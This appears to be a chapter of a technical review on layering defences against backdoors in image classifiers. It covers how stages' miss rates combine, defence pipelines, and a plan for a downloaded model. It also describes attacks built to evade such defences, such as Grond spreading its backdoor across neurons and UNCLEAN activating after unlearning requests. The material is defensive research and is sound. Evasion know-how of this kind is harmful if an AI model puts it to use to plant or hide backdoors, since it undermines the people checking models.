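2. *Pattern subtraction.* A network predicts any pattern that someone has blended into the image, and the defence subtracts it. The network learns from patterns blended at 10 to 40 per cent strength, and from clean images for which it should predict nothing.
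3. *Noise and restoration.* The defence adds light noise to break up faint triggers, and a diffusion model restores the image in 20 steps.

Li and colleagues tested all eight on/off combinations of these stages. The table gives the ASR (%) on CIFAR-10 for five of the attacks they tested. SIG is a clean-label attack that adds a faint wave pattern to the image, and BPP slightly reduces the number of colours in it.

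| Active stages | BadNets | Blended | SIG | BPP | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 89.7 |
| Patch removal | 0.9 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 89.7 |
| Pattern subtraction | 94.9 | 26.1 | 14.9 | 76.0 | 59.7 |
| Noise and restoration | 95.0 | 53.1 | 98.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Patch removal and pattern subtraction | 1.7 | 26.2 | 14.9 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Patch removal and noise | 2.8 | 52.7 | 98.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
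| Pattern subtraction and noise | 93.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| All three | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

Each stage was necessary against at least one attack in the table. Without patch removal, BadNets still succeeded on more than 90 per cent of images, whichever other stages were active. The defence needed two stages against Blended and SIG. Noise alone hardly affected SIG, but it lowered the ASR from 14.9 to 2.7 per cent once the defence had subtracted most of the wave.

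Li and colleagues' results show some interference between the stages, although they conclude that there is none. The classifier labelled 90.7 per cent of BadNets images correctly with patch removal alone, but only 84.7 per cent with all three stages, because the other two altered images that no longer contained a trigger. Pattern subtraction alone reduced BPP's ASR to 76.0 per cent, but this benefit disappeared when patch removal came first.

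Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, the full pipeline left an average ASR of 2.5 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 92.0 to 87.7 per cent. The stage-by-stage results do not include clean accuracy, so it is unclear how much of this loss each stage caused. When Li and colleagues trained the defence on CIFAR-100 images instead of CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by a further 5.3 points and the ASR rose by 1.1 points.

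### Lite-BD: a second stage that runs only when needed

BDFirewall puts every image through all three stages. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) uses the classifier's predictions to decide whether an image needs a second stage. Miah and Bi first compared ten simple transforms on 100 images for each of five attacks, and found that shrinking an image and enlarging it again disrupted triggers most.

Lite-BD shrinks each input by a random amount and enlarges it with a network trained to restore fine detail. If this changes the predicted label, the defence treats the trigger as broken and keeps the new image. If the label stays the same, Lite-BD removes one band of spatial frequencies at a time, from coarse shapes to fine texture, and checks the label after each removal. When removing any of several bands changes the label, it keeps the version without the highest of those bands, because fine texture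 usually matters least to the content. If no removal changes the label, it returns the original image.

On CIFAR-10, Lite-BD reduced the average ASR over ten attacks from 99.9 to 7.2 per cent and clean accuracy from 93.3 to 88.2 per cent. In the same tests, ZIP left an ASR of 40.4 per cent and SampDetox 29.4 per cent. Lite-BD did less well on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes. Clean accuracy there fell from 93.7 to 73.4 per cent. On traffic signs, BadNets still had an ASR of 54.4 per cent.

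The stopping rule may explain part of the lost accuracy. Lite-BD treats any change of label as a sign that it has removed a trigger, but shrinking a clean image or removing a frequency band can also change its label, replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. Trying more bands increases both the chance of disabling a hidden trigger and the chance of mislabelling a clean image. Miah and Bi report their main results for the two stages together, so these figures do not show separately how much protection the frequency stage adds and how much it reduces accuracy.

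## Choosing and ordering the stages

Most papers report how often a single defence fails, so a defender who wants to combine several has to estimate how often the combination will fail. That rate depends on whether the stages miss the same triggers.

### How miss rates combine

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 triggered inputs through two stages, and each stage would miss 100 of them on its own. If both miss the same 100, all 100 get through and the second stage adds nothing. If they miss completely different inputs, none get through. If the misses are independent, the second stage misses a tenth of the 100 that reach it, so about 10 get through.

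For three stages, let $M_i$ be the event that stage $i$ misses an input. The pipeline's miss rate is

$$P(M_1 \cap M_2 \cap M_3) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\,P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2)$$

If the stages fail independently, the pipeline's miss rate is the product of their separate miss rates. If they tend to fail together, it is higher. But provided that no stage changes how well the others work, it is at most the smallest of the separate rates, because an input that gets past every stage has also got past the best one.

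The three defences that Liu and colleagues tested on printed fours in 2017 had miss rates of 0.002 (decision trees), 0.059 (retraining) and 0.098 (autoencoder). If they failed independently, the combination would miss

$$0.002 \times 0.059 \times 0.098 \approx 0.0000116$$

or about 1 trigger in 86,000. Without independence, the most a defender can say is that it would miss no more than 1 in 500. The experiment was too small to settle the matter even if Liu and colleagues had run the defences together. They tested the trees on 1,016 printed fours, so a miss rate of 0.002 means that about two got through.

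A modest correlation is enough to spoil the product. If two stages have miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of triggers that both miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

With two miss rates of 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.2, this is 2.8 per cent, not 1 per cent.

Averaging miss rates over several attacks makes the problem worse. If two stages each miss 1 per cent of patches and 90 per cent of blended pictures, and the two kinds of attack are equally common, each stage has an average miss rate of 45.5 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives 20.7 per cent. Even if the stages fail independently within each kind of attack, the true combined miss rate is 40.5 per cent, because most blended pictures get past both. A defender should therefore combine miss rates separately for each attack and give most weight to the worst result,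 since the attacker chooses the trigger.

Some attacks get past several kinds of defence. *IU* (2026) describes one whose attack success rate was still 81.9 per cent after fine-tuning and 82.2 per cent after Fine-Pruning, less than 4 percentage points below the undefended rate. STRIP and SCALE-UP, which screen inputs, detected it poorly. The attack in *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) also evaded Fine-Pruning and STRIP. Neither paper tests the defences together, but adding input screening to model repair does little against an attack that defeats both.

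### Checking the product against DeepSweep

DeepSweep fine-tunes a model on distorted images and then distorts the model's inputs. Qiu and colleagues tried the same six transforms in each stage alone and in both together, which allows a rough test of whether the two stages' effects are independent. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) as a proportion.

| Attack | Transforms only | Fine-tuning only | Product | Measured together |
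|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 perturbation | 0.420 | 0.390 | 0.164 | 0.205 |
| L0 perturbation | 0.135 | 0.110 | 0.015 | 0.080 |
| Watermark on faces | 0.360 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

All three measured rates are higher than the products, but each comes from only 200 images. The watermark result amounts to two images. For the L2 attack, the trigger worked on 41 images, compared with about 33 expected under independence, a gap that could easily be chance. The L0 result is harder to explain by chance, because the trigger worked on 16 images instead of the expected three.

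Some of those 16 images may be ordinary mistakes, because the defended model misclassified 19.5 per cent of clean images in this test. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2 per cent of images would get the attacker's label without any trigger, which is more than the product predicts.

The transforms also worked less well after fine-tuning. On the original model, they stopped 86.5 per cent of L0 triggers. On the fine-tuned model, they lowered the ASR only from 0.110 to 0.080, a reduction of 27 per cent. That model had trained on images distorted in the same way, so it may have become better at recognising what remained of the trigger after distortion. Because both stages used the same kind of distortion, the result might differ for a less similar pair, such as an autoencoder and a pruned network.

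Combined stages can also leave a lower ASR than the product of their separate rates. Against the Blended attack, BDFirewall's pattern subtraction alone left an ASR of 26.1 per cent and its noise stage alone left 53.1 per cent. The product is 13.9 per cent, but together they left 4.0 per cent. Against WaNet, the same two stages left 59.7 and 1.4 per cent separately but 2.6 per cent together, which is worse than the noise stage alone. Each stage altered the images that the next one received, so even the smallest separate rate was not a reliable upper limit on the combined rate. That limit is most reliable for stages that don't change each other's inputs or the model, such as two screens that both examine the original image.

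### What extra stages cost

If either of two screens can reject an input, their false positives add up. With false positive rates $f_1$ and $f_2$, the share of clean inputs rejected is

$$1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)$$

if the errors are independent, and never more than $f_1 + f_2$. Two screens that each miss 5 per cent of triggers and wrongly flag 1 per cent of clean inputs would together miss 0.25 per cent and reject 2 per cent. A defender could instead reject an input only when both screens flag it. The false positive rate would then fall to 0.01 per cent, which helps when triggers are rare, but the miss rate would rise to 9.75 per cent.

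Accuracy losses also accumulate. The backdoored networks of 2017 classified 97.8 per cent of handwritten digits correctly. Retraining lowered accuracy by about 2 points and the autoencoder by 2.4, so using both would leave about 93.4 per cent if the losses add. The decision trees would then reject 12.2 per cent of the digits. If rejections were unrelated to errors, the system would accept and correctly classify only 82 per cent of clean digits.

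However, the accuracy losses from different stages do not always add up. In DeepSweep's test against the L2 attack, both fine-tuning the model and transforming its inputs reduced accuracy no more than fine-tuning alone, because the model had learned to classify transformed images. A defender who plans to reconstruct inputs should therefore include reconstructed images in the repair data.

To decide whether a stage is worth its cost, a defender also has to judge how much harm a successful trigger does. Let $t$ be the share of inputs that carry a trigger, $\Delta m$ the fall in the share of triggers that succeed, and $\Delta c$ the extra share of clean inputs that the system rejects or misclassifies. If a successful trigger does as much harm as $H$ ordinary errors, the stage is worth adding when

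$$t \cdot \Delta m \cdot H > \Delta c$$

The table applies this to the 2017 defences, assuming independent misses and one trigger per 10,000 inputs. The last column gives the value of $H$ at which the stage breaks even.

| Stage added | Already in place | Fall in successful triggers (points) | Cost on clean inputs (points) | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Nothing | 93.3 | 2.0 | 210 |
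| Autoencoder | Nothing | 89.4 | 2.4 | 260 |
| Decision trees | Nothing | 99.0 | 12.2 | 1,200 |
| Autoencoder | Retraining | 5.3 | 2.4 | 4,400 |
| Decision trees | Retraining | 5.9 | 12.2 | 21,000 |
| Decision trees | Retraining and autoencoder | 0.6 | 12.2 | 211,000 |

The trees have by far the lowest miss rate, but retraining is a better first choice because it causes far fewer ordinary mistakes. Adding the trees to the other two defences makes sense only if a successful trigger is at least about 200,000 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. That might be true for a model that controls the lock on a weapons store, but not for one used in a photo album. These figures assume that the model has a backdoor. If the chance of that is only 1 in 100, every break-even value is 100 times higher.

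### Def\Con: predicting which defences conflict

Some defences undo each other. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose a way to predict this without running the defences. Their method, Def\Con, takes two defences in the order in which the defender applies them and works through up to four questions:

1. Do both act at the same point, whether before, during or after training? If they do, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
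2. Does the later defence change the whole model or the whole dataset? If so, it will probably override the earlier one, and Def\Con predicts a conflict. If it changes only some examples or predictions, or nothing at all, Def\Con predicts none.
3. Does the earlier defence rely on a weakness in the model, such as a backdoor? If not, Def\Con predicts no conflict.
4. Does the later defence remove that weakness, either deliberately or as a side effect? If so, Def\Con predicts a conflict.

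An owner can add an ownership watermark by training the model to give a chosen label to images with a secret mark. If someone else's model behaves the same way, that is evidence of theft. The watermark is a backdoor with a legitimate purpose, so a later defence that removes backdoors will tend to remove it too.

Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with a simpler rule, under which two defences are compatible if they act at different points and conflict if they act at the same one. They scored both methods by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a method identifies correctly. Guessing would score 50 per cent on this measure.

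| Test | Def\Con | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Eight pairs with results from earlier papers | 90% | 40% |
| 30 pairs that Duddu and colleagues tested | 86% | 36% |

The simple rule scored below 50 per cent because it identified none of the conflicts. Def\Con identified all three conflicts among the eight known pairs. Among the 30 new pairs, it initially found five of the eight conflicts, for a balanced accuracy of 81 per cent. Adjusting one pair's settings removed a conflict that Def\Con had missed, which raised the score to 86 per cent. With so few conflicts, one more mistake would have changed the scores considerably.

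One of Def\Con's remaining mistakes involved a backdoor defence. Duddu and colleagues trained a model to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to fool it, and then pruned the model to remove a backdoor. Pruning reduced accuracy on adversarial examples from 76.6 to 46.0 per cent for small pictures of clothes, and from 37.4 per cent to zero for faces. Def\Con had predicted no conflict because adversarial training does not rely on a backdoor. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the two defences depend on some of the same weights.

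Most of the pairs protect against different risks, such as theft and unfairness. Duddu and colleagues left out the only pair in which both defences target backdoors, fine-tuning and pruning, because the two have the same objective. They also left out training-data filtering, which they did not consider robust. Using Def\Con to plan a backdoor pipeline therefore goes beyond their work. Def\Con also does not predict the loss of accuracy. Computing requirements are easier to estimate, because training computation and run-time delays add up.

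### Conflicts within a backdoor pipeline

Fine-Pruning is a useful test of this extension. It fine-tunes the whole model after pruning has already changed it, so the two steps should conflict according to Def\Con's second question. They complemented each other in the original experiments, but fine-tuning sometimes restored the backdoor in DeepSweep's tests. A predicted conflict is therefore a reason to test a pair rather than reject it outright.

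The best direct evidence of a conflict concerns the ownership watermark. When Duddu and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked clothing classifier on clean images, recognition of the watermark fell from 99.9 to 10.2 per cent, about the same as in a model that never had one. None of the watermark settings they tried solved the problem. The natural remedy is to repair the model first and add the watermark afterwards, although a later scan for backdoors might then flag the watermark.

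The same problem could affect defences that deliberately plant a backdoor. Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, train a model to respond to the defender's own secret trigger. When present, this trigger counteracts the attacker's. The method, PDB, requires control over training, so someone who downloads a finished model cannot use it. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) classes it with other defences that perform better by assuming a stronger defender.

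*Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023) describes a similar method in more detail. The defender finds some suspicious training images, adds a visible stamp to them and replaces their labels with estimates of the correct ones. Training on these images makes the stamp cancel the attacker's trigger, so the defender stamps every input at run time.

No experiment described here tests these methods with other stages, but the watermark result suggests that a later repair could erase the defensive backdoor and leave the stamp useless. Reconstructing an input with an autoencoder or diffusion model could also erase the stamp, so any reconstruction should come before stamping. Trigger inversion, which searches a model for hidden triggers, might flag the defender's backdoor as an attack.

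Repair can also remove the evidence that other stages need. Trigger inversion finds the shortcut that a backdoor creates, so the defender should run it before the repair. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) also recommends detecting the backdoor, then identifying the trigger, before removing the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) calls detection indispensable before any mitigation. That seems too strong for a defender who suspects a kind of trigger that detectors miss, but searching first doesn't harm the model.

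STRIP, which blends other pictures into an input and checks whether the prediction changes, probably has a similar problem. If a repair cuts a trigger's ASR from 99 to 20 per cent, the trigger still works on a fifth of images, but it may be too weak to survive the blending, in which case STRIP would treat those images as clean. One solution is to screen inputs with the original model, whose backdoor is intact, and take the final prediction from the repaired one. This solution is inferred from how the screen works. But if an attacker modifies a trigger to reactivate the backdoor in the repaired model, the new trigger might not work on the original, and the screen could miss it.

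It is safer to screen inputs before reconstructing them, or at least to recalibrate the screen on reconstructed images. A defender sets a screen's threshold using ordinary clean images, but reconstructed images are smoother or contain invented details, so their scores may differ. Xian and colleagues' guaranteed limit on false positives would then no longer apply. Reconstruction may also weaken a trigger enough to hide it from the screen without disabling it.

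### Measuring a pipeline's existing resistance

A defender who controls training should find out how easily the model learns a backdoor before adding any defence. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, measure this by planting a backdoor of their own:

1. Choose a random pattern that covers 5 per cent of an input, and a target label.
2. Add the pattern and label to a small share of the training data, and train the model as usual.
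3. Measure how often the pattern produces the target label on new inputs.
4. Repeat with larger and larger poisoning rates.

The *resistance point* is roughly the poisoning rate at which the ASR is halfway between its minimum and maximum. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, it was 0.006 per cent, or three images out of 50,000. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 27 models for each audit, which takes about four hours on one graphics processor at eight to ten minutes per model.

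The planted pattern is large so that the model learns it more easily than any realistic backdoor. An attacker would gain little from a trigger this large, because a patch covering 2 to 10 per cent of an image can fool an unpoisoned model. The result is therefore meant as a lower limit on the number of images a real attacker would need, although it comes from experiments, not a proof.

The next step is to search for training settings that raise the resistance point, such as a different learning rate or some random noise in the labels. Developers already run searches like this to improve accuracy, so the training code can stay the same. On CIFAR-10, the best settings raised the resistance point from three images to 16 and lowered accuracy from 89.3 to 86.5 per cent. Raising it about a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42 points. The resistant settings can also make the model less accurate on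 rare classes, because a setting that stops a model learning from a few poisoned images also makes it harder to learn from a few unusual clean ones. This happened with cats when only 500 of the training images showed them.

A defender can use the audit to work out how accurate a training-data filter needs to be. In the earlier example, a filter that found 95 per cent of 500 poisons left 25 behind. For a strengthened version of the Narcissus clean-label attack, the resistance point was about nine images with ordinary settings and 33 with resistant settings. Since 25 is between these two numbers, the filter and the resistant settings together might stop an attack that would probably survive either one alone. They might not stop it completely, because some triggers work below the resistance point.

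Mithridates measures how a training process would respond to poisoned data, so it does not cover supply-chain attacks and cannot show whether a finished model already contains a backdoor.

### A plan for a downloaded classifier

A defender who has downloaded an image classifier with its weights and has 10,000 clean, labelled images can use screening, reconstruction and repair, but has no training data to filter or training process to audit. The plan below uses 5,000 images for repair, 3,000 to calibrate the screen and 2,000 for a final test. It keeps these sets separate because a model tends to be unusually confident on images it has trained on, so a threshold or accuracy estimate based on them would be misleading.

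1. **Save an untouched copy and search it for triggers.** The search comes first because repair could destroy the evidence. If it finds a suspiciously small trigger, the defender keeps the pattern and the target class for the repair. If it finds nothing, the model may still have a large, warped or input-specific trigger.
2. **Choose a reconstruction method.** The defender needs to do this before the repair, even though reconstruction happens at run time, so that the repaired model can learn to classify reconstructed images. SemPurify, which blurs an image and restores it with a diffusion model, is one option. At about half a second per image, processing the 5,000 repair images would take some 43 minutes.
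3. **Repair a second copy on original and reconstructed images.** If the search recovered a trigger, the defender adds it to some of these images and keeps their correct labels. If not, a repair may still be a sensible precaution, but one with a low cost on clean models is preferable.
4. **Search the repaired model.** This checks whether the repair removed any trigger that the first search found. It may also reveal a new one, because *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant until the victim fine-tunes the model.
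5. **Build the screen from the untouched copy and calibrate it on original images.** BaDExpert suits this plan because it compares the original model with a copy that retains only the backdoor. It also needs a copy trained on correct labels, and the repaired model might serve that purpose.
6. **Test the whole pipeline on the last 2,000 images.** The defender measures accuracy, false positives and the success of any recovered trigger with all the stages in place.

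The defender should test the repair before relying on it. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning that worked on one set of backdoored models left an average ASR of 36.9 per cent on another. Neural Attention Distillation, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as a teacher, initially failed on all 14 of their models because the fine-tuning had left the teacher's backdoor intact. With a better teacher, it worked on 13. The defender can plant a few known backdoors in spare copies of the classifier and see which repair settings remove them. Success on these copies is encouraging but not conclusive, since the real attacker may have trained the backdoor differently.

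At run time, each image goes to the screen first. An image that passes goes straight to the repaired model, and a flagged image goes through reconstruction before the repaired model classifies it. This avoids refusing to answer and limits the cost of reconstruction to a small share of clean images. Using the rule of Xian and colleagues, 3,000 calibration images allow the defender to set a false positive limit of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence:

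$$0.05 - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 3{,}000}} \approx 0.025$$

The threshold should therefore flag at most 75 of the 3,000 images. If 5 per cent of clean inputs need reconstruction at half a second each, the average delay is about 0.026 seconds. The loss of accuracy should also be small, although the screen may tend to flag images that are already hard to classify.

The protection depends on how the stages interact. Suppose the screen misses 10 per cent of triggers, the repaired model still responds to 5 per cent, and 10 per cent survive reconstruction. If these failures are independent, the share of triggers that succeed is

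$$0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.0095$$

or just under 1 per cent. If the triggers that survive the repair are the same ones that the screen misses, it is 5 per cent, and the screen and reconstruction add nothing.

The input stages matter more if the repair fails. Zhu and colleagues showed that a modified trigger can reactivate a repaired backdoor. If reactivation raised the repaired model's response to the trigger from 5 to 80 per cent, the same calculation gives an ASR of about 15 per cent with the input stages and 80 per cent without them. This assumes that screening and reconstruction work as well on the modified trigger as on the original.

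Refusing flagged images instead of reconstructing them would lower the ASR in the first calculation from 0.95 to 0.5 per cent, but the system would reject up to 5 per cent of clean inputs. Refusal may be better for a face-recognition lock, where reconstruction might leave a trigger such as glasses in place.

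## Testing a pipeline against an attacker who knows it

The miss rates in the plan above come from published attacks, whose designers did not know the plan. An attacker who knows it can look for a backdoor that gets past every stage, so the defender needs to test the pipeline against attacks built for it.

### What the attacker knows and controls

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a *static* attacker, who uses existing methods regardless of the defence, from an *adaptive* attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. A backdoor attacker may know only which kinds of stage the defender uses, or may also know the code, settings and thresholds. A cautious tester assumes the attacker knows all of these, because many defenders run published code with its default settings. Defenders can more easily keep secret the things they can replace,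 such as the images in a clean reference set or the random numbers behind a transform.

An attacker's options also depend on what they control. Someone who contributes training examples can choose the trigger, labels and poisoning rate to suit the defence, as Qi and colleagues did with Adap-Blend. Someone who trains the model can also shape how the network responds to the trigger. Either can change the trigger at run time, and some attackers can ask the model's owner to alter the model after release.

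### Lessons from adversarial examples

The best-known evidence on adaptive attacks against combined defences concerns adversarial examples, which need no backdoor. He and colleagues asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one, and attacked three combinations:

- *Feature squeezing* classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a copy smoothed by a median filter. It flags the image if the model's probabilities for any two versions differ too much. Its designers chose the two alterations to complement each other, because reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few.
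- An ensemble of specialists adds classifiers that each know only some of the classes to one that knows them all. Disagreement between them suggests an attack.
- Three separately published detectors run together and flag an image if any of them finds it suspicious.

Adaptive attacks defeated all three. The table shows how much the attacker had to change an image on average, measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered versions, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

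| Combination | Dataset | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

Feature squeezing had done well against static attacks, with its designers reporting that it correctly classified 99.74 per cent of a mixed set of clean and adversarial images. The adaptive attack succeeded on every image that He and colleagues tried. The defence did make the attack harder on MNIST, where the altered images were at a distance of 4.76 from the originals, equivalent to changing every pixel by 17 per cent of the brightness range. On CIFAR-10 the equivalent change was about 1 per cent.

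On CIFAR-10, the combination was easier to beat than colour reduction alone. This is odd because an image that gets past the combined detector must receive similar predictions with and without colour reduction, so it will usually beat colour reduction as well. The attack on colour reduction alone probably hadn't found the smallest change that worked. A weak test attack can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

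He and colleagues also checked whether images made to evade one of the three detectors evaded the others. The table shows the percentage that did.

| Image made to evade | Detector that reads the image | Detector that reads inner layers | Detector that measures density in the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that reads the image | 100 | 43 | 96 |
| Detector that reads inner layers | 51 | 100 | 92 |
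| Detector that measures density | 21 | 18 | 100 |

The density detector caught at most 8 per cent of the images made to evade either of the other two detectors, so it added little to them. The detectors' misses were again correlated, even though each image was made to evade only one detector.

By 2020, most papers on adversarial examples included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences published at leading conferences and broke all of them, though almost all had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

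Several lessons from Tramèr and colleagues apply to pipelines. The tester should attack the complete defence, including any preprocessing, because an attack that ignores a component may fail for reasons unrelated to security. A complicated defence often fails when only one or two of its components do, and an attack aimed at those components is simpler and stronger. Combining defences can also do harm. Many designers had added adversarial training to their defences, and Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences they studied, so running a standard set of attacks is not an adaptive test.

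### Why the comparison with backdoors is only partial

Someone making an adversarial example can study the finished, defended model and keep adjusting the image until it works. A backdoor attacker has to plant the poisoned examples or weights before the defender filters the data, repairs the weights or picks reference images. The attacker can test the attack on a copy of the pipeline beforehand, but cannot replace poisoned examples once the filter has removed them. Unlike an adversarial example, the trigger also has to work on many images.

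In other ways the backdoor attacker has an easier task. They help shape the model, and the trigger need not be faint if nobody looks at the inputs. They can also adjust the trigger after the defender has finished, as in the reactivation attacks of Zhu and colleagues. The 2017 result is therefore a good reason not to trust a combination tested only against static attacks, though it does not show that combined backdoor defences must fail.

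### Grond: hiding in inputs, features and parameters

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* introduces Grond, the closest thing to a backdoor designed against several kinds of defence. The attacker trains the model and supplies it to the victim. The trigger is a faint pattern that resembles features of the target class and changes no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255. The poisoned images keep their correct labels. During training, the attacker evens out neurons that have become unusually sensitive. This spreads the backdoor across the network, whereas pruning and many kinds of fine-tuning assume that a few prominent neurons carry it.

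The table gives the ASR (%) after several repairs on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. CLP prunes the channels that could most amplify a small change in the input. FT-SAM is a form of fine-tuning that reduces unusually large weights.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP | Fine-tuning | I-BAU | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 71.7 | 1.1 | 49.0 | 44.0 | 76.0 | 2.8 |
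| WaNet | 99.4 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Narcissus | 99.6 | 96.5 | 49.2 | 97.8 | 92.9 | 51.7 | 24.0 |
| Adap-Blend | 99.7 | 95.5 | 67.7 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 37.3 | 22.4 |
| Grond | 98.0 | 99.7 | 94.0 | 87.9 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 80.1 |

At least one repair worked against each of the twelve older attacks, and FT-SAM cut the ASR of all twelve to 24 per cent or less. None of the nine repairs brought Grond's ASR below 80 per cent. Grond resisted repair because of its evening-out step. On one architecture, FT-SAM left an ASR of 2.4 per cent without this step and 92.0 per cent with it. Even a defender who knew the exact trigger could not prune the neurons most sensitive to it without losing clean accuracy.

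Trigger inversion did no better. Neural Cleanse flagged 5 of 20 Grond models at a 5 per cent poisoning rate and 1 of 20 at 0.5 per cent. Even the 5 detections are weak evidence that it works against Grond, because in experiments by Xu and colleagues it also flagged 5 of 11 models that had almost no poisoned data.

A filter called confusion training found 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned images at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, it found only 90 of 250 and flagged 6,738 clean images. Without a defence, the attack still had a success rate of 92.9 per cent at 0.5 per cent poisoning, so an attacker who expected this filter would use the lower poisoning rate. A buyer who receives only the model's weights could not run the filter.

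*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* tests 17 defences one at a time, so it does not show how well Grond would work against a pipeline. None of the 17 reconstructs the input. Reconstruction is an obvious stage to test next, because added noise and a diffusion model might disrupt Grond's trigger, a faint pattern spread over the whole image, as BDFirewall's third stage did with the WaNet and BPP triggers. However, an attacker could prepare for reconstruction by making the trigger stronger.

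### What attacks still leave visible

If hiding a backdoor from one stage tends to expose it to another, a pipeline has an advantage over a single defence. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with ten attacks, including Grond. They call any measurable difference between clean and backdoored behaviour a *footprint*, and measure three kinds. The input footprint is how much the trigger changes the image. The feature footprint is how far the representations of triggered images lie from those of clean ones. The parameter footprint is how much the backdoor depends on a few identifiable channels.

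A different attack had the smallest footprint in each space: BPP in the input, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters. Grond was the most balanced across the three, but in its worst space it still ranked near the middle, at about the 42nd percentile.

Tajalli and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between measures of footprint across 76 backdoored models. A positive correlation means that attacks with a large footprint on one measure tend to have a large one on the other.

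| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two input measures | +0.69 |
| Two feature measures | +0.61 |
| Two parameter measures | +0.50 |
| Input and feature | −0.09 |
| Input and parameter | −0.28 |
| Feature and parameter | +0.42 |

Attacks that change the image less tend to stand out somewhat more in the weights. The study also compared footprints with the results of ten defences. The results of defences that examine inputs were most closely associated with input footprints, those of detectors based on representations with feature footprints, and those of repairs with parameter footprints.

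This supports combining stages that act on different parts of the pipeline. Grond survived nine weight-based repairs, so a defender facing it would have little reason to add another. Pairing a repair with a stage that works on inputs is more promising, because the correlation between an attack's footprints in the inputs and in the weights is slightly negative. Footprints in the features and in the weights overlap more, so a filter based on representations and a pruning method may miss some of the same attacks.

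However, a correlation of −0.28 is weak, and it describes existing attacks, most of which targeted only one kind of defence. An attacker only needs to stay below each stage's threshold, and a middling footprint may be small enough. Tajalli and colleagues also knew the trigger when they took their measurements, and a defender normally does not.

A small footprint can also mean that the attack failed. Adap-Patch had an attack success rate (ASR) of only 30.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a 5 per cent poisoning rate. When the study left out models with an ASR below 60 per cent, the same three attacks still came first, but only two Adap-Patch models remained.

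Grond may overcorrect by pushing one parameter measure too low. The measure is an upper limit on how much any channel can amplify a change in its input. On CIFAR-10, it was 6.1 for a clean network, 17.8 for an attack that plants its backdoor in a single channel per layer, and 3.6 for Grond. Grond's value was also below the clean one on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, but not on Tiny-ImageNet. A defender might detect Grond by looking for unusually low values as well as high ones. This idea is untested, and an attacker who knew of the check could presumably aim for a normal value.

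### Backdoors that change after a deletion request

The tests so far assume that the model doesn't change after the defender checks it. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR can oblige a model's owner to remove the influence of a person's data. Owners may do this by *machine unlearning*, which adjusts the trained weights instead of retraining the model without the deleted examples. An attacker who contributed data can request its removal.

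Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025), in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, describe UNCLEAN, a backdoor that is weak until the model unlearns certain clean images. The poisoned images come from the target class and from other classes, and all have correct labels, so the model receives conflicting evidence about which class the trigger indicates. Unlearning clean images from the other classes removes much of this conflict. The attack success rate on four datasets was 26 to 28 per cent before the unlearning request and 48 to 94 per cent afterwards, depending on the dataset and the unlearning method. The request contains no poisoned images for a filter to find.

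Defences applied during the training phase did not prevent this. With the unlearning method that usually helped the attacker most, the final ASR was 68 to 100 per cent after Neural Cleanse, which never listed the true target class among its suspects. After I-BAU, it was lower but still 57 to 71 per cent.

Some features of the experiment would make the attack easier to notice in practice. The models were weak, only 70.8 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 before unlearning. With the same unlearning method, accuracy on the deleted images fell to zero. An owner might expect that drop after deleting a whole class, but not after deleting a few people's photographs, which a properly retrained model should still recognise.

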